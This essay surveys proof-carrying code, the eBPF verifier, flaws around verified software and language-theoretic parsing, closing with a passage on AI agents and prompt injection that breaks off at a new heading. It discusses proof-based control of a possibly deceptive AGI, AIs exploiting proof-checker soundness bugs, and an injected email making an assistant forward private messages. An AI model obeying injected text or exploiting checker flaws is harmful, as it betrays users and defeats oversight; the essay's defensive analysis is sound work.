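*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) proposed proof-carrying code, in which a program's author delivers it with a proof that it obeys the host's rules. The host checks the proof once, before running the program. Finding a proof may take a lot of ingenuity, but checking one is routine, because the checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted inference rule. The host therefore doesn't need to trust the author or the tool that found the proof.

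### One read at offset 8

The host, which might be an operating system's kernel, first publishes a safety policy with three parts:

- A procedure that turns any program into a formula called the verification condition. If the formula is true, the program never breaks the rules.
- The axioms and rules of inference that a proof may use.
- A precondition, which is what the host guarantees at the moment it starts the program.

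Here is a very small example for the DEC Alpha, the processor Necula and Lee used. In their model of it, programs read memory in words of 8 bytes. The host puts an address in register r0 and guarantees that the 16 bytes starting there are readable. If rd(a) means that the word at address a is safe to read, the precondition is:

for every i, if 0 ≤ i < 16 and i is a multiple of 8, then rd(r0 + i)

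The program has two instructions. It loads the word at r0 + 8, and then it returns. The procedure starts at the last instruction and works backwards. The return adds no requirement, while the load requires that its address be readable. The author therefore has to prove this:

for every value of r0, if the precondition is true, then rd(r0 + 8)

The proof is short:

1. The precondition covers every i, so it covers i = 8.
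2. 0 ≤ 8 < 16, and 8 is a multiple of 8.
3. Therefore rd(r0 + 8).

When the package arrives, the host recomputes the formula from the code it received and checks that the proof establishes it. Suppose an attacker has changed the offset from 8 to 16 in transit. The host now derives rd(r0 + 16), which the enclosed proof doesn't establish. The attacker can't supply a valid proof either, because 16 < 16 is false. If somebody alters the code in a way that leaves the proof valid, the altered code is also safe to run.

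The axioms need to be chosen carefully, because a single false one might let an attacker prove that a dangerous program is safe. In ordinary arithmetic, for example, adding a number and then subtracting it always gives back the starting value. But a register holds only 64 bits, so sums that are too large wrap round, and Necula and Lee's version of this rule applies only if the starting value fits in a register.

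The same method can enforce the rule about records. In another of their examples, a kernel lets a program write to a data word only if the tag in front of it is nonzero. A program that tests the tag before writing is easy to prove safe, and the kernel adds no test of its own.

### Packet filters

Necula and Lee tried the method on packet filters, small programs that the kernel runs on every incoming network packet to decide whether an application wants it. Their policy let a filter read the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, but write only to the scratch area. It allowed only forward jumps, so every filter had to finish. They wrote four filters by hand in machine-level code. IP, ARP and TCP in the table are network protocols.

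| What the filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof (bytes) | Time to check (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets to one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code, and the proof checker took about five pages of C. After the check, the filters ran at full speed, about ten times faster than filters for the Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF), which interpreted and tested each instruction as it went, and about 25% faster than filters with masked addresses. The TCP filter made up for the time spent checking its proof after 1,200 packets compared with BPF and after 28,000 compared with masking. On the network used for the measurements, 28,000 packets arrived in about half a minute.

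Producing the proofs was harder. Their theorem prover, which they call a toy, needed 5 to 10 seconds per filter, and a programmer sometimes had to supply a fact about arithmetic. Loops caused more trouble because a proof about a loop needs an invariant, a statement that is true each time the loop repeats. For a 39-instruction checksum routine, they had to write the invariant themselves. Proofs can also grow exponentially with the length of the program, although theirs didn't. A year later, Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* presented the method for any host that receives programs from strangers and added more case studies.

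### Shrinking what the host relies on

The proof checker was small, but the host also relied on the procedure that produces the formula. *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel, 2001) reports that this procedure took 23,000 lines of C in a later system from Cedilla Systems. If the procedure overlooked one kind of instruction that reads memory, the formula would omit a requirement, and the host would check a proof of the wrong statement.

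Appel's remedy was to remove the procedure and have the host define, in logic, how each machine instruction changes the registers and memory. An instruction that breaks the policy has no next state in this definition. A program is safe if every state it can reach has a next state, and the program's author has to prove this from basic logic and arithmetic.

*A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) describes a system for checking programs on the Sparc processor with fewer than 2,700 lines of trusted code. An earlier proof-carrying system for Java needed 36,000, and ordinary Java runtimes needed between 50,000 and 200,000. The paper cites a finding that the first browsers to run Java had about one security bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, 36,000 lines would contain about a dozen bugs and 2,700 lines about one, which somebody reading the whole checker would have a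 fair chance of finding.

Of the 2,700 lines, 1,865 are the specification, mostly a description of the processor. Appel and colleagues give the reason for counting them: "An accurate checker does no good if it checks the wrong theorem." The formula from the first section shows what a reviewer gains from a correct proof and what is left. Let Beh(Spec) be all the runs that the specification permits. The proof establishes that every run of the real program is among them, and it follows that

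Beh(Actual) − Beh(Intend) ⊆ Beh(Spec) − Beh(Intend)

Any remaining vulnerability is therefore a run of the program that the specification permits but its designers didn't want. A reviewer can search for it in the specification without reading the program. For example, the packet-filter policy permits a filter that rejects every packet. Someone had to consider whether that was acceptable, and the policy's designers presumably decided it was, since it harms only the application that installed the filter.

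### Linux looks for the argument itself

BPF's successor, eBPF, lets programs run inside the Linux kernel for networking, monitoring and security. These programs arrive without a proof, so a part of the kernel called the verifier has to establish that they are safe. It follows the paths through a program and records what each register might contain, including the range of possible values and which bits are known. It rejects the program if a memory access might go out of bounds, if an instruction reads a register that hasn't been set, or if it can't show that the program finishes. The range checker from the first section uses a simpler form of this analysis.

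The verifier's main file had roughly 2,000 lines when eBPF entered Linux in 2014, and it now has more than 20,000. Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, a letter to the kernel's developers, explains why adding to the verifier takes so much work. Anyone who adds a fact for it to record must work out how every instruction affects that fact, and when the verifier may treat two states as the same and skip one.

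Mistakes in the verifier are dangerous. At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in 2020, Manfred Paul exploited an error in how the verifier calculated ranges after comparing 32-bit values (CVE-2020-8835). The verifier accepted a program that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Most Linux distributions now let only privileged users load eBPF programs.

Researchers have tried to repair the verifier in two ways. Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues spent four years proving parts of its value tracking correct. They found that some of its operations are unsound on their own, but a later step corrects the results. *Approximation Enforced Execution of Untrusted Linux Kernel Extensions* instead has the kernel stop a program if its actual values leave the ranges the verifier calculated. A mistake in a range then causes a halt instead of a takeover, but this requires some checks while the program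 runs.

The verifier also rejects safe programs, and its error messages don't help much. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026) reproduced 235 rejections in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*. A message reports where the verifier stopped, but the mistake is at the earlier point where it lost information needed to prove the program safe.

### Programs that bring proofs to the kernel

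Sun gives an example of a false rejection. A program shifts a random 32-bit number right by 31 places, filling every bit with a copy of the sign bit, so the result is 0 or −1. A bitwise AND with −134 then gives 0 or −134. If the result is negative, the program compares it with −136. The two are never equal, but −136 is consistent with both the range and the known bits that the verifier has calculated. So the verifier follows a branch that the program can never take, finds an instruction there that reads an empty register, and rejects the program.

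Sun's design, the eBPF Certificate Framework, lets the kernel request a proof at this point. The verifier writes down the calculation that led to the branch and a formula that, if true, would allow it to continue. A program outside the kernel looks for a proof with a solver of more than 500,000 lines. The kernel doesn't have to trust the solver, because it checks the proof itself with about 5,000 lines of code. A person can see in a minute that the branch in the example is impossible, but the proof has 715 steps and takes up 17,244 bytes.

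*Prove It to the Kernel*, the paper behind the design, appeared at the SOSP conference in October 2025. With the new framework, the kernel accepted 403 (79%) of 512 programs that the verifier had rejected. Proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the largest took up to about three seconds to check. The kernel checks a program only when it loads it, since a check that long would be far too slow to run for each packet.

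This work reduces false rejections, but it doesn't shrink the trusted computing base, because it adds a proof checker and keeps the old verifier. Sun argues that the checker is much easier to review than its length suggests, because each of its 50 rules can be understood on its own. That seems right, but a reviewer who wants to rule out another mistake like the one in 2020 still has to read the verifier.

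*Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) proposes something closer to Necula and Lee's original idea. A tool outside the kernel would find all the invariants, and the kernel would only check them. The prototype handles part of eBPF, and Fink describes the results as preliminary. *VEP*, by Wu, Feng and colleagues, asks programmers to write part of the argument as annotations, which a small checker uses later. Fink considers the safety policy a central problem, because it has to cover every kernel function that an eBPF program may call, and those functions keep changing.

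### What verified software has withstood

The proofs described so far cover limited rules, such as staying inside a packet. Some projects have proved that an entire program does what its specification requires. The best known is the seL4 kernel. In 2009 its developers published a proof that its C code, about 8,700 lines, behaves only as an abstract specification of some 4,900 lines permits. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools. Designing and writing the kernel took a little over two person-years. Testing and use had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before the proof began in earnest, and the proof uncovered another 144.

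The 2009 proof assumed that the C compiler, about 600 lines of assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware were correct. Researchers later extended the proof to the machine code for one kind of processor, so it no longer relied on the compiler there. They also proved that seL4 keeps programs from reading or changing each other's data without permission, which is more useful to a security reviewer than 4,900 lines of specification. The proofs still don't cover leaks through timing. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many Intel processors that let ordinary programs read kernel memory. seL4's developers had to change the kernel to protect users of those chips, even though nobody had found a mistake in the proof.

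CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine-level program it produces behaves as the source program allows. In 2011, Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr tested it with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs and compares the results they give under different compilers. They reported more than 325 bugs to compiler developers, and every compiler they tried sometimes produced wrong code. The bugs they found in CompCert were outside the proof. Most were in the front end, which reads the source text and was unverified at the time. Another arose because CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. After the developers fixed these bugs, Csmith found no more wrong code in about six years of processor time. This is stronger evidence than most security claims have, because Csmith exposed serious mistakes in all the other compilers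 tested under the same conditions.

DARPA's HACMS programme (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) tested seL4 against human attackers. In 2015 its engineers ran seL4 on the mission computer of Boeing's unmanned Little Bird helicopter and put ordinary Linux software in a separate partition. A red team of professional hackers had access to that partition and six weeks to reach the rest of the helicopter from it. They could crash the partition, but they couldn't escape from it or disturb the flight.

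A hostile government could spend much longer than six weeks on an attack, and a failed attack is weak evidence about attacks the team didn't try. But the engineers had given the attackers access that real attackers would first have to gain. The proof covered the barrier between the partitions, not everything on board, so the Linux software could have many vulnerabilities without endangering the flight.

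### Flaws around the proofs

In a 2017 study, Fonseca and colleagues looked for bugs in three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in which several computers cooperate to store data or run a service. They found 16 bugs: 11 in the thin layer of unverified code that connects each system to the network and the disk, three in specifications, and two in the verification tools. They found none in the verified protocols, although unverified systems often have bugs there.

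One of the bugs in Verdi's unverified layer let a client hide extra commands inside an ordinary request, because the code that packed requests into messages didn't properly separate data from commands. In IronFleet, a specification didn't require a server to carry out each request exactly once, so the proof would have succeeded even for a bank server that sometimes made the same payment twice.

A 2026 test concerned lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean, which is both a programming language and a system for checking proofs. One of its main theorems states that decompressing what the library compressed returns the original data, for any input smaller than a gigabyte. This guarantee is weak by itself, because a library that left all data unchanged would also satisfy it, and the theorem doesn't cover files that an attacker has written by hand. The agents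 also proved other things, including properties of the compression format.

The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how its author had an AI agent attack the library without telling it about the proofs. In more than 105 million test runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two flaws outside it. The proofs deserve only limited credit for the absence of memory errors, because Lean is a memory-safe language and would prevent most of them without any theorems.

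The first flaw was in Lean's runtime, which is written in C++. To make room for n bytes of data, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes. A 156-byte ZIP file could list the size of its contents as 2^64 − 1 bytes. The sum wrapped round to 23, so the runtime reserved 23 bytes and then accepted as much data as the file supplied. The notes for Lean 4.28.1, released on 14 April, list a fix for the overflow (Lean, 2026). The second flaw was in lean-zip's archive parser, which nobody had verified. The parser passed on the listed size without comparing it with the size of the file, so a false size could exhaust the computer's memory and crash the program.

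Lean's proof checker failed in July 2026. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) explains that Lean's kernel, the program that checks its proofs, sometimes didn't confirm that a field belonged to the kind of record it was taken from. Somebody had used this flaw to publish a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem in mathematics, and Lean accepted it. So did Nanoda, an independently written checker used as a second opinion. Brossard used the same flaw to prove that 0 = 1. Anything can be proved from a false statement, including that a malicious program obeys a safety policy.

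An attacker could exploit the flaw only by getting a victim to build or check a malicious Lean project. Lean's developers had a fix in a test version within a day of the bug report. An honest mathematician would be very unlikely to run into this flaw, but with proof-carrying code, the attacker may write the proof. Brossard reports that Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, said "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels" and that he expected more cases.

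The table sorts these failures by where the flaw lay.

| Flaw | Where it lay | What a reviewer would have had to read |
|---|---|---|
| A request may run twice (IronFleet) | Specification | The list of promised properties |
| Oversized numbers in instructions (CompCert) | Specification | The model of the processor |
| Programs read kernel memory (seL4 and Meltdown) | Assumptions | The processor's design |
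| Overflow when reserving memory (Lean) | Assumptions | The language's runtime |
| Proof that 0 = 1 (Lean) | Tools | The proof checker |
| Commands hidden in requests (Verdi) | Unverified surroundings | The code that packs messages |
| False size crashes the program (lean-zip) | Unverified surroundings | The archive parser |

A reviewer of verified software can skip a lot of code and should probably start where verified and unverified code meet. Most of Fonseca's bugs were there, and so were both of lean-zip's. Several of these flaws involve unverified code that accepts outside data too readily, which is why researchers have also built verified parsers. The processor is the hardest item in the table to review because the people who rely on it usually can't see its design.

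### Should AI systems have to supply proofs?

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes extending this approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. People would state requirements formally, and would build and use powerful AI systems only with a proof that the systems meet them. An AI whose workings nobody understands could still take part by supplying a proof that each action it recommends is safe. The paper describes this approach as the only path that guarantees safe and controlled AGI.

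Like Necula and Lee's work, the proposal relies on the difference between finding a proof and checking one. An AI may be far more intelligent than the people who check its proofs, and it may want to deceive them, but it can't prove a false statement to a sound checker, so they don't have to guess what it is planning. The Lean flaw shows how much this depends on the checker being sound, though small checkers are among the programs that people can examine most thoroughly.

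Stating the theorem is much harder. For a packet filter, safety means that certain addresses are readable. Nobody has a comparable definition of harm to people, and a proof about the physical world also needs an accurate model of that world. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require knowing what it does inside every kind of body it might reach. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says biologists don't know what a large share of human RNA does, and calls such proofs "wildly past the state of the art". Even with perfect knowledge of physical laws, the proof needs the starting conditions. A proof that a robot arm will never hit anyone gives no assurance if the arm's sensors have missed a child behind the machine.

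*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who adds that the next revision of physics could make a proof irrelevant. He also doubts that anyone could prove in advance that a real AGI would keep its original goals, and he expects that a design simple enough for such a proof would need an infeasible amount of computing power.

The best reply is to prove a narrower claim. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that an AGI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions, so the guardrails can go around the actions. A laboratory's DNA synthesiser, for example, could reject any order that lacks a digital signature from a biosafety office. Its makers would then have to prove that the control software never starts a job without a valid signature. That claim concerns a fairly small program, much like the claims proved about seL4. The proof requires no biology,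 so it would hold even if an AI invented a pathogen nobody had thought of.

Requiring code to carry a proof seems to be a good answer for machines with a few well-defined controls. It doesn't work as well for an AI that mostly talks to people, because persuasion doesn't go through a control that could be specified in logic. The synthesiser's makers also have to assume that nobody will open the case and wire the motors to another computer. The biosafety office still has to decide which sequences to sign, so the original question about biology is left to people who may be overworked or easy to fool.

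Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to produce verified software, but he rejects it as a substitute for other work on AI safety. One of his reasons is that a developer who insisted on proofs instead of building generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. That objection could weaken if AI systems make proofs easy to write, but the lack of an adequate model of human biology would remain a problem.

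## How much does a restricted input format remove?

Several of the flaws around verified software were in parsers, the parts of a program that turn incoming bytes into structured data. For example, lean-zip's archive parser passed on a false size that could crash the program. A parser is often the first code an attacker's bytes reach, and it usually runs before the program has checked who sent them. Simpler formats are easier to parse correctly, so a designer can remove some attacks by choosing one.

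### Input that acts as a program

This idea is the basis of language-theoretic security, or LangSec. Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues presented LangSec in 2011 in *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*. A formal language is a set of strings, such as the valid messages of a network protocol or the valid files of an image format. A parser should act as a recogniser for its language, accepting every string in the set and rejecting all others.

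Sassaman and colleagues treat an exploit as a program that the attacker writes in the form of input. The program runs on a "weird machine", an accidental computer made up of everything the receiving software lets input do, bugs included. In 2021, attackers built one to break into iPhones through Apple's iMessage. They sent a PDF whose file name marked it as an animated image. It contained a picture in JBIG2, an old format for scanned pages that can combine patches of pixels with logical operations such as AND and XOR. A memory error in the decoder let these operations reach memory outside the picture. The attackers combined more than 70,000 operations into a small computer that could add and compare 64-bit numbers, and ran the next stage of the attack on it. The same memory error would have been much harder to use in a format without logical operations.

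If a format is expressive enough, an attacker doesn't need a memory error. Log4j is a logging library for Java, which is a memory-safe language. Until December 2021, it had an intentional feature that treated certain text inside a log message as an instruction to look something up on another server, and the answer could make the program run the attacker's code. Anyone who could get text into the log, for instance by typing it into a login form, could take over the machine.

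LangSec's first design principle is that an input language should be no more powerful than the task requires. A log, for example, needs only plain text. Sassaman and colleagues present the principle as an extension of least privilege, in which computing power is a privilege to grant sparingly.

Because of Rice's theorem, a sound program checker must reject some safe programs. A format's designer can avoid this problem by choosing a language whose parser always finishes and accepts exactly the valid inputs. If the language can express arbitrary programs, no parser can decide in every case whether an input is valid in the sense the programmer intended.

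### Check all of it, then act

LangSec's practical rule is that a program should check that the whole input is well-formed before it acts on any part. Suppose a bank's program reads a file of 1,000 payment orders and carries out each one as it reads it. If line 901 is malformed, the program will already have sent 900 payments when it reaches the error. A program that follows the rule rejects the file before it pays anyone, and the code that makes payments never receives a malformed order.

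Many programs mix checking input with processing it. Bratus explains how this happens in *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake, Data Modeling, and Data Design*. A protocol's specification usually lists the sizes and types of its fields in tables, which programmers can turn into code automatically, but it describes the relations between fields in English, for example that one field must equal the length of another. Programmers leave the checks of these relations to the main program, which may use a value before checking it.

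Bratus also warns against "input sanitization", which means searching the input for dangerous pieces and removing them. A web server might delete every "../" from a file name so that nobody can climb out of the permitted directory. An attacker can send this name:

....//secret

If a server deletes "../" from the file name "....//secret", the remaining characters join to form "../secret". The original name was probably harmless, and the cleaning made it dangerous. A parser that accepts only names made of letters, digits and one dot would have rejected the original name.

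### When two programs read the same bytes differently

Many attacks exploit differences in how two parsers interpret the same message. Web browsers rely on certificates to confirm that they have reached the right site. Sassaman and colleagues describe an earlier study that compared how programs read the names in these certificates. One test certificate listed www.badguy.com, two banks and a wildcard. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, returned only the first name. Internet Explorer accepted the certificate for both banks, and Firefox accepted it for every site on the web. An issuer that read certificates as OpenSSL did could have approved one for badguy.com without noticing that it also worked for a bank. In *Corpus-wide Analysis of Parser Behaviors via a Format Analysis Workbench*, Menon and Woods (2023) mention a similar case in which two common parsers for web requests read the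 headers differently, and attackers could use the difference to obtain private files.

For some kinds of language, but not others, a general procedure can test in advance whether two parsers accept the same inputs.

| Kind of language | Example | Can one procedure compare any two parsers of this kind? |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | Dates written like 2026-10-07 | Yes |
| Deterministic context-free | Correctly nested brackets | Yes |
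| Context-free in general | A text followed by itself backwards, with no mark in the middle | No |
| Context-sensitive | A number of any size, followed by that many letters | No |

A parser for a regular language needs only a fixed number of states, like the two-state monitor for reading files and sending messages. A short program can therefore check whether two such parsers accept the same inputs. If one parser has 5 states and the other has 6, running them side by side on the same input can produce at most 30 combinations of states. The program visits every combination that some input can reach. The parsers accept the same inputs unless one parser accepts and the other rejects in one of those combinations.

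A parser for nested brackets has to keep track of how many are still open, so a fixed number of states isn't enough. In a deterministic context-free language, the parser never has to guess how to continue, and Géraud Sénizergues proved in 1997 that a procedure also exists for checking whether two such parsers accept the same inputs. A text followed by its reverse is harder because a parser reading from left to right has to guess where the middle is.

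No procedure can correctly determine, for every pair of context-free grammars, whether they generate the same strings. Such a procedure could also determine whether any program finishes, which Turing showed to be impossible. For any program P, one can write a context-free grammar that generates every string except a complete, correct record of P running until it finishes. If P never finishes, there is no such record, and the grammar generates every string. Comparing this grammar with one that generates all strings would therefore show whether P finishes.

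Testing still has some value, because a search through longer and longer inputs will eventually find any input that only one parser accepts. If there is no such input, the search never ends, so it can't prove that the parsers agree.

This result rules out a single procedure for all pairs, but someone may still find a proof for a particular pair. It also assumes that inputs can be of unlimited length. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman et al., 2011) classes formats with length fields as at least context-sensitive, which would include most network protocols. But a two-byte length field has only 65,536 possible values, so a format that consists of one such field and its payload has a finite number of messages and is technically regular. For such formats, the obstacle is the enormous number of cases rather than undecidability.

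Two parsers can accept the same input and still interpret it differently. JSON, a popular text format for exchanging data, has a simple grammar, but its standard doesn't settle what a repeated name means. Given {"amount": 5, "amount": 5000}, one parser may read 5 and another 5,000. If the system that approves payments uses the first parser and the system that makes them uses the second, an attacker can get a payment of 5,000 approved as a payment of 5. The most reliable remedy is to generate both parsers from a single description that gives every input exactly one meaning.

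### A length that doesn't match

Many binary formats consist of a type, a length and a value. Suppose the type takes one byte, the length takes two, and the rest is the payload. A server receives these six bytes, in hexadecimal:

01 FA 00 61 62 63

The type is 1, and the stated payload length is FA 00, or 64,000 bytes, but only three bytes of payload have arrived, the letters "abc". If the server is meant to send the payload back and relies on the stated length, it will send "abc" followed by 63,997 bytes of whatever is next in its memory.

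Let n be the number of bytes received and L the claimed length. A single comparison rejects the message:

L = n − 3

Here n − 3 is 3 and L is 64,000. The length field can have 65,536 values, but only one passes for a six-byte message, so the reviewer doesn't have to think about what an attacker might do with the others.

Before making the comparison, the server must check that n is at least 3, because a shorter message has no complete length field. Writing the test as L + 3 ≤ n and storing the sum in 16 bits introduces a new mistake. If L is 65,535, the sum wraps round to 2, and the message passes. The overflow in Lean's runtime arose in the same way.

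OpenSSL lacked this comparison until April 2014, and the resulting flaw was called Heartbleed. A computer can send a "heartbeat" to check that an encrypted connection still works, and the other side has to return the payload. OpenSSL copied as many bytes as the heartbeat claimed to contain, without checking how many had arrived. Each request could obtain up to about 64,000 bytes of the server's memory, which might include passwords or the private key that proved the site's identity. Real heartbeats also end with at least 16 bytes of padding, so the repaired code tests whether 1 + 2 + L + 16 is at most the number of bytes received. The protocol's standard, written in English, already required programs to discard heartbeats with an excessive length, but the programmer left that rule out of the code.

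A memory-safe language would usually have stopped the copy at the end of the buffer. But some programs reuse one large buffer for every message because it is faster. Position 64,000 is then inside the buffer, so the language allows the read, and the reply contains remnants of other people's messages. Comparing the lengths prevents the leak in both cases.

### Generated parsers in Hyper-V

Microsoft has used parsers with machine-checked proofs in Windows for several years. Swamy, Ramananandro and colleagues (2022), in *Hardening Attack Surfaces with Formally Proven Binary Format Parsers*, describe the tool that generates them, a version of EverParse. A programmer writes down the format in a notation called 3D, which resembles C. The format of the six-byte message would look roughly like this:

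```
typedef struct _MESSAGE(UINT32 n)
where (n >= 3) {
  UINT8    type;
  UINT16BE length { length == n - 3 };
  UINT8    payload[:byte-size length];
} MESSAGE;
```

The condition in braces after `length` is the comparison that OpenSSL lacked. EverParse translates the description into F*, a language for writing programs together with proofs, and then produces C code. The proofs show that the C code stays inside the buffer, that its arithmetic doesn't overflow, and that it accepts only what the description permits. If the programmer leaves out the line with `where`, EverParse rejects the description because n − 3 could be negative.

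The parsers work in the virtual switch of Hyper-V, Microsoft's virtual machine monitor. The switch runs in the host's kernel and passes network traffic to and from the guests, any of which may be hostile. Swamy and colleagues described nearly 100 kinds of message in about 5,000 lines of 3D. EverParse turned these into about 23,000 lines of C in 82 seconds, and the new parsers replaced handwritten ones. They met Microsoft's limit of a 2% increase in processor time per byte, and in some configurations they were slightly faster than the old code.

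Some of the packets are in memory that the guest and host share, so a hostile guest could change a length after the host has checked it, as a hostile library could in Firefox without RLBox's copying. EverParse prevents this by proving that the generated code never reads the same byte twice. If the guest changes a byte before the host reads it, the host checks the new value, which the guest could have sent at the start.

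Swamy and colleagues depart from the LangSec rule in one respect. A packet contains several protocols, one inside another, and the switch checks each layer as it reaches it instead of checking the whole packet first. This saves time, but the code for an outer layer may already have acted before the switch finds that an inner layer is malformed. A reviewer has to make sure those early actions do no harm.

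A separate team at Microsoft reviewed the new code and tested it with fuzzers, which are tools that try to make a program fail by sending it huge numbers of random or altered inputs. The fuzzers found no bugs in the parsers. Several fuzzers became nearly useless because the parsers rejected all their inputs, so none reached the code behind the parsers. The developers then began using the format descriptions to help the fuzzers produce valid messages.

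This is good evidence that proven parsers are practical in a demanding commercial product. We have less evidence of how many attacks they prevent, since Microsoft kept the details of its security reviews private and published no count of vulnerabilities before and after. A reviewer can read 5,000 lines of description instead of 23,000 lines of C, but must also rely on EverParse's tools and read the rest of the switch. Sassaman and colleagues distinguish a well-formed message from one that is acceptable at this point in the conversation, and a format description covers only whether the message is well formed. Such a description would not have caught the 2026 flaw in Firecracker, where a guest could change a queue's size after the device had started, because the problem was the timing of the change.

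The formats in Hyper-V are mostly flat, with one field after another. *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* (Ramananandro, Ebner and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to formats in which items can contain other items to any depth. A simple parser for such a format calls itself once per level, so an attacker can use up the memory set aside for calls by sending a deeply nested message. The paper's parsers use a fixed amount of this memory however deep the nesting goes. The paper presents verified C and Rust code for CBOR, a compact binary format similar to JSON.

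A restricted form of CBOR provably has only one valid encoding for each value. This matters whenever a program identifies data by a hash of its bytes. In Bitcoin's early years, anyone could re-encode the signature on a payment without changing what the payment did. This changed the payment's identifier, so a company that searched for the old one could conclude that the payment had failed and pay again.

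In Wuffs, a language from Google for reading untrusted files, programmers write the decoder themselves, and the compiler rejects it unless it can prove that no array access goes out of bounds and no calculation overflows. The compiler does this before the program runs, so the decoder doesn't lose time on bounds checks. Wuffs code also can't open a file or use the network. It can still misread a format, because the compiler has no description of the format to check it against. The same is true of the parsers that Chromium's developers have rewritten in Rust.

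### A thousand pages of PDF

Adding this kind of precision to a format already in wide use is much harder. In 2018, DARPA started a programme called SafeDocs to make documents safe to open, with PDF as its main test case. The PDF standard is 1,000 pages of English and refers to more than 70 other documents. DARPA (2023) cites research in which attackers altered signed PDFs so that a false signature looked valid.

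*Room for Disagreement*, an article by Galois, a software research company that took part, describes an ambiguity that had been in PDF since the first version in 1993. A small image inside a page can state its width under the name `Width` or the abbreviation `W`. The standard didn't specify what to do if an image had both, with different values. Galois made a test file with eight images, most with this kind of conflict, and opened it in six well-known viewers. The results differed widely, so two people could have opened the same contract and seen different pictures.

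The engineers noticed the problem when they tried to write the rule in DaeDaLus, their language for describing formats, because a formal description has to cover every case. The committee in charge of PDF decided that the abbreviation takes precedence. By June 2023, SafeDocs had submitted 117 such clarifications to the standard, and the standards body had approved solutions for 88. The PDF Association's *SafeDocs’ latest research into securing PDF* (2021) reports that a machine-readable model of the format contained 514 kinds of object with 3,551 entries, which gives some idea of how many rules a programmer has to get right.

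Diatchki, Dodds and colleagues (2024) report in *Daedalus* that they described 20 formats in the language, including PDF. A red team attacked several PDF parsers and found defects in all but theirs. The result is encouraging, but it comes from the parser's developers and concerns a reference implementation rather than a product with millions of users.

DARPA's *SafeDocuments (SafeDocs) Program* (2025) makes the bigger claim that organisations can use the tools now and "eliminate 80% of data ingest vulnerabilities". DARPA doesn't explain how it arrived at this figure, so it is best read as an aspiration. The corrections to the standard are a more solid achievement, but they don't change the viewers people have already installed.

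### Old files and rich documents

Designers who control both ends of a connection can choose a deliberately tiny language, as in a voting machine that reads its ballots in one. But nobody can withdraw PDF, because people already have billions of PDF files, many of which break the format's rules. The PDF Association says that 20% of existing files contain features newer than the PDF version they're labeled with. A viewer that rejected every irregular file would be safer, but its users would switch to one that opened them. An old principle of internet engineering is to be liberal in what one accepts from others, and Sassaman and colleagues blame it for much of the disagreement between parsers.

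According to DARPA's *Safe Documents*, SafeDocs' approach was to define a simpler subset of PDF and build translators that convert existing files into it. A company could then run the translator on its incoming mail, and its employees' viewers would need to support only the subset. But the translator still has to read the original, more complex files, so it is exposed to attack in place of the viewers.

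Dangerzone, a free program for journalists who receive files from strangers, handles this by putting the translator in a sandbox and making its output extremely simple. Inside the sandbox, an ordinary converter turns each page into coloured dots. What comes out is a width, a height and three bytes of colour per dot. The program outside then builds a new PDF from the dots. For a page 1,240 dots wide and 1,754 high, the colours must take up exactly

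3 × 1,240 × 1,754 = 6,524,880 bytes

and any other length is an error. If a malicious file takes over the converter, it can produce a misleading picture, but every sequence of 6,524,880 bytes is a valid picture and none of them is a command. The reviewer can concentrate on the sandbox and the short program that reads the dots.

The new file loses its links, fillable forms and digital signatures. Text recognition software can make the text searchable again, with some mistakes. A journalist who only wants to read a leaked memo will hardly mind, but a tax office that needs the numbers people typed into a form can't use a picture. Commercial rebuilding tools keep more of the document by copying approved elements into a fresh file. This brings back some of the complexity, because somebody has to decide which of PDF's many features are safe and write code that reads them correctly.

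No format can exclude a harmful message that is also a legitimate one. An invoice with a criminal's account number is still a valid invoice, even after Dangerzone has converted it to pixels. A narrower language sometimes helps. Sassaman and colleagues point out that a shop's search page should never send a command to delete a customer table, even though the command may be valid for the database, so the page can use a small subset of the database's language that can't delete anything. Similarly, a company could accept payment orders only for suppliers on a list and only up to a fixed amount. Somebody then has to maintain the list, and a criminal may try to talk them into changing it. Even this kind of restriction is hard to apply to instructions in plain English, such as an email to an AI agent, because no grammar separates the data in them from the commands.

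## Do the same constraints protect AI agents that read untrusted text?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as functions that search a mailbox, send a message or pay a bill. The user describes a task in plain English, and the model selects which tools to call. Much of the text it reads during the task comes from strangers. Prompt injection is the use of such text to make the model follow an outsider's instructions. For example, a stranger's email might make an assistant forward the user's private messages.

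### Why filters have trouble

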